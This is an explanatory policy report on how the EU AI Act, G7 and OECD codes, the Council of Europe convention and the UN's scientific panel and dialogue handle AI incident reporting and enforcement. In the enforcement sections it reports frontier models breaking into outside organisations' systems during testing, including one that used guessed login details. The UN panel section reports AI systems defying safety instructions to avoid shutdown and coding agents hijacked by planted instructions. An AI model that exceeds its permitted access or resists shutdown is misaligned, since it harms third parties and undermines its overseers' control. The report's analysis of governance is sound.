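Suppose the developer has released its model and signed the Code. On 1 October 2027 a logistics company discovers intruders in its network. On 6 October the developer finds from its own records that the attackers used its chatbot to write and run much of the attack.

The first report is due by 11 October, five days after the developer made the connection. It covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response so far and any recommendations for the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know how the attackers got past the safeguards, it can say so and leave the analysis of the causes for later, but it can't delay the whole report.

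If the developer files on 11 October, an update is due by 8 November. If it closes the gap in its safeguards and resolves the incident on 19 November, the final report is due by 18 January 2028. That report must explain which of the model's outputs contributed to the attack, which inputs produced them and why the safeguards failed. It must also describe any related pattern found in the developer's monitoring, including near misses. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

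If the developer had also suspected on 6 October that the attack had irreversibly damaged the control system of a major port, it would have had to report by 8 October. If it had not signed the Code, these deadlines would not themselves bind it, but it would still have to report any serious incident without undue delay.

The Hiroshima Code would encourage the developer to share information about the breach with other organisations and authorities, but it sets no deadline and designates no office to receive the information. The Reporting Framework includes questions about how a company handles incidents in general, which the developer could answer truthfully without mentioning the logistics company. The developer would have nowhere at the UN to report the breach.

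#### When a breach is serious enough

The law in this example is less clear than the dates. The Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category, but the AI Act's definition does not. A breach meets the Act's definition only if it also leads to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property.

The EU AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it, according to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI filed a report on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Act may not have required one, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no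 formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says that the AI Office sent the requests in October after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations. This suggests that regulators still need a clear list of what companies must hand over, even when those companies are willing to talk.

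Guidance from the Commission could settle the threshold, but its main draft so far (European Commission, 2025) concerns a different duty under Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins notes that the draft does not address reports under Article 55. Developers cannot safely assume that the Commission will interpret the same definition the same way for both articles.

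The draft guidelines aim for consistency with the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which is separate from the Hiroshima questionnaire. The framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, covering matters such as the type of harm and the system involved, so that governments can compare cases from different countries. The OECD imposes no duty to report and no deadline. A regulator in Tokyo could use the format to understand a case from Brussels, but only if somebody had reported the incident and the authorities were free to share it.

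G7 ministers recognised part of this problem in October 2026. According to 春夏冬, their chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. The ministers left the details to later talks.

### Trade secrets and security

Public disclosure can reveal a developer's training methods to competitors and help attackers. After the breach at the logistics company, for instance, the most useful part of the final report would be the exact sequence of inputs that defeated the chatbot's filters, because other developers could test their own models with it. Criminals could also use that sequence to attack those models.

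The EU gives different readers different amounts of detail. Officials see the sensitive parts, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. The arrangement depends on how well the AI Office protects its files from spies and competitors. It also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether officials have asked the right questions.

The OECD publishes every report unredacted and tells organisations not to include confidential or sensitive information. This reliably protects secrets, but it limits the reports to what companies are willing to make public. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting material, but its officials do not assess the substance of a report, so this material is not equivalent to the AI Office's confidential file.

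Secrecy explains only part of the vagueness that Bogen and colleagues found. They suggest asking companies whether the safety team is independent of the product teams, who decides in a high-risk situation, whether the board oversees the process, and whether anyone has independently audited parts of the report. A developer could answer all of these questions without helping an attacker or revealing a training method. Companies are more likely vague because a candid company may look worse than a vague competitor, and under a voluntary system it gains little by being candid first.

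The best argument for making some public disclosure compulsory and uniform comes from emissions reporting. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the United Kingdom required them to report emissions annually. The comparison with AI is imperfect because emissions are measured in tonnes, and nobody has a similar unit for the risk of losing control of a model. A compulsory AI report could therefore let readers compare companies' procedures long before it let them compare risks.

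### How far one report could serve both systems

The hypothetical developer could use much of the same text in its EU safety framework and the G7 questionnaire, including its descriptions of who manages risk, how it tests models, how it protects their weights and how it handles incidents. It would be easiest to write the EU documents first and then adapt their published summaries for the questionnaire, because the summaries already leave out the secrets.

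A developer that reports to the OECD must still meet its EU duties separately. The OECD report describes the whole organisation once a year, while the AI Office needs a Model Report on the specific model by the day of release. The OECD report also cannot replace the technical information that customers receive, an incident report due in five days, or the training-content summary, which has its own template. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to complying with any other framework.

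A developer could not send its complete EU file to the OECD, because the OECD would publish it. The developer would also have to write separate answers for the G7 on research priorities and global problems.

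## How compliance is enforced

Of the three bodies, only the EU can make a developer hand over documents and fine it for refusing. The European Commission has held these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and uses them through the AI Office. Developers' duties had already applied to new models for a year, as Wilson Sonsini told its clients, but before that date the Office could only ask for documents.

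### What can start a case

The AI Office can look into a company on its own initiative. Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets it monitor whether providers comply with the law, and whether signatories of the EU Code of Practice follow it. It might act on an incident report, a gap in a Model Report or a newspaper article.

The EU's scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. It gives the AI Office a ground for testing the model but does not oblige the Commission to act. The panel's 60 independent experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules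 and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. The firm with the legal research tool could complain if the hypothetical developer never sent the technical information it owed. Employees of a developer can report violations through a separate whistleblower tool. A third tool lets anyone complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including the developer's chatbot, because the same company makes both the chatbot and its underlying model.

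### Requests for information

Most contact between the AI Office and developers is informal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Suppose the hypothetical developer had released its model with a biology score of 53% and only its usual safeguards, although its own framework required stricter ones. The AI Office might first ask about this at a meeting. If the answer did not satisfy it, the Commission could use Article 91 of the AI Act to formally request all the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a wrong answer. The developer's lawyers may reply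 on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model turns out to be harmless. This matters because the Commission must rely on the company for most of what it knows about the model.

### Access to the model

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

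The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, including how much access testers get. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that nobody there can watch what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the developer might read the questions and train its model to do well on them before the evaluation is over.

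In the biology case, the testers could fine-tune a version of the model that has no safeguards and rerun the laboratory-planning tasks, so they would no longer depend on the developer's figure of 53%.

Outside experts must be independent. The Commission has to consider their contracts with any AI provider, including competitors of the company under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but a strict reading would rule out many of the best candidates, because the evaluators who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that make them. A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

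### Corrections and withdrawal from the market

Once the European Commission has found a problem, it can request three kinds of measure under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests.

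The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company for better safeguards, but not before it can ask the company to withdraw its model, which would cost the company far more. Every measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

The developer might avoid an order by promising, in a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, to filter questions about biology and limit some functions to vetted users. The Commission could then make these promises binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. If the developer later broke its promises, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

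The usual enforcement process could take months. In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* (first-sight) finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is probably the Commission's fastest power, and perhaps the most open to legal challenge. The Act's articles on supervising model providers do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted.

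The effectiveness of withdrawal also depends on how much control the developer has over the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. If it has published the weights, people who downloaded them still have them, and a recall would only stop new downloads from the company's own site.

### Fines

The Commission may fine a provider that has broken the Act "intentionally or negligently", according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same article covers wrong or missing answers, refusal to give access and failure to carry out a requested measure. There is one cap for all of them:

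maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For the hypothetical developer, with a turnover of €20 billion in the preceding financial year, 3% is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. For firms with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed amount is higher, and it can be severe for a small firm. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that.

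In practice the fine could be far below the cap. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. A developer that filed one document late is unlikely to be fined €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The percentage cap is still lower than in two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act for online platforms (6%) and the General Data Protection Regulation (4%).

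Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions, provided they do not show them to the company.

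The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which means they can cancel, lower or raise it. Under the EU treaties, going to court does not by itself suspend a decision, so a developer told to stop selling a model would have to ask the judges for a separate order to keep selling it during the case.

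### The first requests and possible cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, but on 1 September the Commission said there were more than 30, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). With so many recipients,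 the requests look more like a general inspection than a sign that the office suspects particular companies.

The AI Office asked OpenAI about its models breaking into Hugging Face, and Anthropic about its models breaking into three other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin in October that these requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October, which would make them a second round, but Virkkunen may have been describing requests from August.

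The Commission could open formal proceedings next. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that it was preparing cases against both companies and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no case or fine against either company.

A third developer, Google, disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. The reports on possible formal cases name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

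#### Whether the Act covers an accident during testing

Any case over these incidents would have to address the Act's exemption for research. The models escaped while their developers were testing them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers that situation. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it includes risks that arise from a model's *development*.

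The exemption should be harder to invoke for a commercial product than for an experiment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's break-in involved two models, including its flagship, Sol. The other, an in-house research model, had the larger role, so OpenAI could argue that most of the damage came from a model outside the Act. The Commission could reply that a company selling one of the two models should have assessed what that model might do in a test.

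Timing is another possible defence. The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A company in that position would probably argue that it cannot be penalised for conduct that predates the Commission's power to fine. That argument would not help if the company had given a misleading answer to a request from August or October, or if the failure in its risk assessment had continued after 2 August.

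### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the unit, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more to supervise, including chatbots and other systems whose makers developed the underlying model.

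Outside help will make up for some of this. The Office can draw on the scientific panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But 36 people cannot closely examine detailed replies from more than 30 companies while also preparing two contested cases against developers with large legal departments, so they will have to prioritize.

The Commission's record with online platforms gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Its strictest duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and within months it had opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. X received its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the case began. Christoph argues that the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously, because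 they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

If a case takes two years, the developer might have replaced the model several times by the end. A fine could still deter the next infringement, but only requests, interim measures and negotiated commitments are quick enough to change how a company handles a model while people are still using it.

### What signing the EU Code of Practice changes

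A company that signs the EU Code of Practice takes on no new legal liability for breaking the Code, because Article 101 of the AI Act punishes infringements of the Act itself. If the hypothetical developer had signed and then reported the logistics breach three days after the Code's five-day deadline, the Commission could not fine it for missing the deadline alone. It would have to find that the developer had failed to report "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The missed deadline would still weaken the developer's case, because by signing it had accepted five days as reasonable.

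Companies that sign the Code get an easier relationship with the regulator. When the duties began to apply in August 2025, the Commission promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). In its guidelines, the Commission also promises them more trust, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests and will have to explain their methods in greater detail, as Christoph notes. If the Commission fines a company, it must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. That will presumably help a company that made an honest effort more than one that signed and did nothing.

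Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused the whole Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In May 2026 Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

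Meta and xAI still face the same 3% cap on fines as everyone else. If the Commission wants the Code to matter, it will have to show that it treats signatories differently, for example by sending non-signatories longer and more frequent requests for information. Otherwise, signatories could reasonably doubt that they gained anything by accepting forty pages of safety commitments.

### Codes without a regulator

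The G7 has no comparable powers. If the hypothetical developer adopted the Hiroshima Code and then ignored it, no G7 official could demand its files, inspect its model or fine it. The OECD can at most remove a company from its list of reporting organisations. The UN cannot even do that, because its resolutions on AI create no duties for companies. Some have proposed an international inspector, but none exists.

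Defenders of voluntary codes argue that companies have other reasons to keep their word. Customers and employees may punish a company that breaks a public promise. Governments can refuse to buy from companies that don't follow a code. Legislators can later turn a code into law, and companies that already follow it will find the change easier.

The evidence on reputation is mixed at best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study relied on what companies had disclosed, so the low score for security partly reflects secrecy. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have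 scored badly. Even so, outsiders cannot reward a company for keeping a promise if they cannot tell that it did.

Compliance with the G7's own reporting scheme is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a report exists. In May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete one. By the end of November, 35 reports had been published, so even if all of them came from that group, more than 15 organisations had not kept their pledge. Completing a questionnaire costs much less than delaying a profitable model, so compliance with harder promises may well be lower.

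Meta's position also suggests that reputational pressure has limits. Any loss of customers or staff from staying out of both the EU Code and the OECD's scheme has not been large enough to change that position.

Procurement could put more pressure on companies, because a supplier loses money if a ministry cancels its contract. But the ministry needs some way to check that the supplier follows the code. Requiring an unverified OECD report as a condition of the contract would give it little more than the supplier's own account. Procurement also has little influence on a developer that earns nearly all its income from private customers.

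National law is the most convincing of the three mechanisms, although it works by making the promise less voluntary. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow it. The company still writes its own rules, much as under the Hiroshima Code, but a prosecutor can enforce them. This law would not apply to the hypothetical developer's model, which is below California's compute threshold. In countries with no such law, the developer's promise would usually be enforceable only under general rules, such as those against misleading consumers.

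Voluntary codes have probably helped governments and companies agree on what counts as good practice, and the EU borrowed from that work. There is much less evidence that the codes make companies take expensive measures they would not have taken anyway.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding international treaty on AI already exists outside the UN, the EU and the G7. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The Council has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine, and it opened the treaty to countries outside Europe too.

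Ten parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, in Vilnius. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy, so the whole G7 has backed the text. China has not taken part.

A state that has signed a treaty must still ratify it, usually with its parliament's approval, before it is bound to carry it out. The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. None of the signatories ratified it in the first year.

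The convention would bind governments directly, and companies only through them. Each party must make sure that its public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This compromise made it easier for countries without a general AI law to sign, but the hypothetical developer could face strict rules in one country and mild guidance in another, even if both governments comply with the convention.

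Parties to the convention must have a way to assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Research is largely exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An accident like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall within the convention, depending on how a government interpreted the exception for testing.

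The Council of Europe's AI convention has weaker enforcement than the AI Act. Governments report their actions to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. The convention sets no fines for companies and creates no inspectors. The European Court of Human Rights, also part of the Council of Europe, rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention would change little for developers in the EU, because the EU plans to carry it out through the AI Act. It could matter more in a country with no AI law, which would have to decide what duties its companies have to the people their systems affect.

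## What the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue do

The UN can collect evidence and bring governments together, but it cannot fine a developer or inspect its models. In August 2025 it set up the UN Scientific Panel to review research on AI and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to every member state. A group of outside experts proposed both in 2024, along with five other ideas that states have mostly not acted on.

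### From seven recommendations to two bodies

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which had served UN Secretary-General António Guterres since October 2023, argued that the world had plenty of AI principles but no process that included everyone. It looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI Principles. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The G7's unique position is less striking than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. That doesn't affect the count of 118, which is the stronger argument for a universal forum.

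In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states committed to creating a panel and a dialogue. They settled the details eleven months later in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The table compares the seven recommendations with what states did about them.

| Recommendation of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Independent scientific panel | Adopted, with thematic briefs when the members see a need instead of every quarter |
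| Policy dialogue twice a year | Weakened to one meeting a year of two days at most, with no mandate to share incidents |
| Exchange for AI standards | Not in resolution 79/325 |
| Network of centres for building AI capacity | Not in resolution 79/325, which only encourages existing UN agencies to do more |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Global framework for AI training data | No framework, though a UN working group is discussing data governance |
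| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Not in resolution 79/325; the UN's general office for digital technology coordinates the Panel's secretariat |

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wanted governments to use the Dialogue to voluntarily share serious AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" what their own agencies could handle. The most important change the General Assembly made was to leave this out of the Dialogue's seven topics. A government can still raise an incident under the topic of safe AI, but nobody has the task of collecting reports. The Dialogue also meets only once a year, which would make it a slow way to share warnings.

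The experts also discussed an international AI agency that could monitor and enforce rules. They did not recommend one but wrote that the case for stronger institutions might change if the risks became more acute.

### How the Panel works

The Secretary-General publishes an open call for Panel members, for which states can nominate candidates, and draws up a list of 40 names. The UN General Assembly then appoints them as a group for three years. The Assembly's rules say that the list must balance regions and genders, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over US opposition. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

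One of the panel's co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The Panel analyses existing research. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no power to demand a company's files or test its models, so it depends on what developers and researchers publish. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military AI. Members may report, for example, that developers set their own risk limits without outside verification, but they are not supposed to tell states to require it. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, adds that the Panel will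 not set rules or enforce standards.

The Panel presents a report at each Global Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Between reports it can publish briefs on single subjects, and it plans some on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### The preliminary report of July 2026

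The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a preliminary report. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The UN released the report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue.

Parts of the report show signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States and uses 1940 as the baseline. The error is minor, but a longer review would probably have caught it.

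The Panel found that progress in AI capabilities had not slowed and might be speeding up. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of the software tasks that leading AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In one set of tests, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on tasks of eight hours. The members warned that models had improved since those tests, so the results showed the minimum that current agents could do.

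The Panel was more pessimistic about safeguards. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers could make popular coding agents carry out harmful commands by planting instructions in documentation or code the agents read, with success rates as high as 84%. The Panel concluded that science cannot guarantee that agents will obey their instructions, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Putting a person at the end of the process, or at every step, does not automatically help.

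The report's cybersecurity section shows why stronger capabilities are hard to classify as good or bad. With help from advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker could have used the same models to look for the same bugs.

The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that few of them measured real-world effects. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act now on little evidence or wait for solid evidence and risk acting too late. They declined to draw conclusions in some areas, including AI's effect on employment. Employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data showed almost no effect.

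According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. However, the Panel wrote in its report that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists. Neither statement is a detailed policy, but a government that opposes new regulation could reasonably read both as recommendations, and the second favours the UN, which hosts the Panel.

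### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February, five months before the Panel's report. The Safety Report grew out of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, while the Panel gets its mandate from the General Assembly.

The Panel also covers more topics than the Safety Report, which concentrates on risks. Its report has sections on the benefits of AI in farming and schools, on children's rights and on smaller languages. In one example, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". That error could kill a patient, although it has nothing to do with frontier capabilities.

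The two reports largely agree on severe risks, and participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought this agreement was helping international forums to converge. Governments should not count it as two independent findings, because the Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, the best-known idea in the Panel's own report. On these risks, the Panel mainly adds a UN mandate, which may make it harder for governments that had no part in the AI summits to dismiss the findings.

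### Doubts about the Panel's independence

That mandate is worth less if readers doubt the Panel's independence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have no way to check the members' integrity, but does not question it. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

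The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. The UN General Assembly required members to disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their terms, but did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The Assembly also wanted voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", which a list of donors without amounts only partly provides.

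Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is fair, though a panel that cannot test models has few alternatives. It could at least say how much confidence it has in each source. The researchers' claim that catastrophic risk gets too much space compared with the harms of existing AI is less convincing. Only two of the report's eight main findings are chiefly about fast-growing capabilities and loss of control, and most of the others concern inequality, disinformation and human rights.

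### The Geneva Dialogue

IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that states formally launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025. They held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and sessions alternate between Geneva and New York. Senior officials give speeches, the Panel presents its report, and governments then discuss set themes with companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The UN General Assembly did not require states to negotiate or approve the summary.

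The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Six months of consultations before the meeting produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United Nations listed four themes for the agenda: the opportunities and wider effects of AI; the gaps between countries; safe AI and compatible rules; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight.

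Sources differ on how many people attended the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gives 163 delegations, which would mean that at least 30 of the 193 member states sent nobody. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100. A White House adviser represented the United States and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

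The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so more investment and cooperation are essential.
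3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for countries to work on compatible approaches.

Few governments would object to the four points, which don't limit what a model may do, set tests for it to pass, or include any funding or deadlines. They also don't assign roles to the many existing initiatives. The points record what two ambassadors heard, and attending placed no obligations on governments.

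Guterres was more specific in Geneva, where he proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, according to Tanner and colleagues. The four points include the protection of children but neither proposal.

### Whether a forum without commitments is worth having

Civil society groups had wanted much more from the summary. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked for a precautionary approach to AI and a list of uses that states should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance and systems that make it meaningfully easier to build weapons of mass destruction. They also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly with each other.

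Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, attribute the problem to the Dialogue's design. The UN has no legal authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments, and researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms on the agenda. They argue that another round of talks therefore adds little unless it leads to action. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to give regulators practical tools such as procurement standards. Governments have shown some of the same impatience. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress.

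Supporters reply that the Dialogue has a different purpose. The United Nations describes it as a "universal home" for cooperation that complements other efforts. Without it, many of the 118 countries outside the seven earlier initiatives would in practice have had no say. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments from the global South to shape AI governance. One said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of writing new rules. The Dialogue's lack of binding force probably also helped attendance, since countries with large AI companies would be more cautious about a meeting that could impose duties on them.

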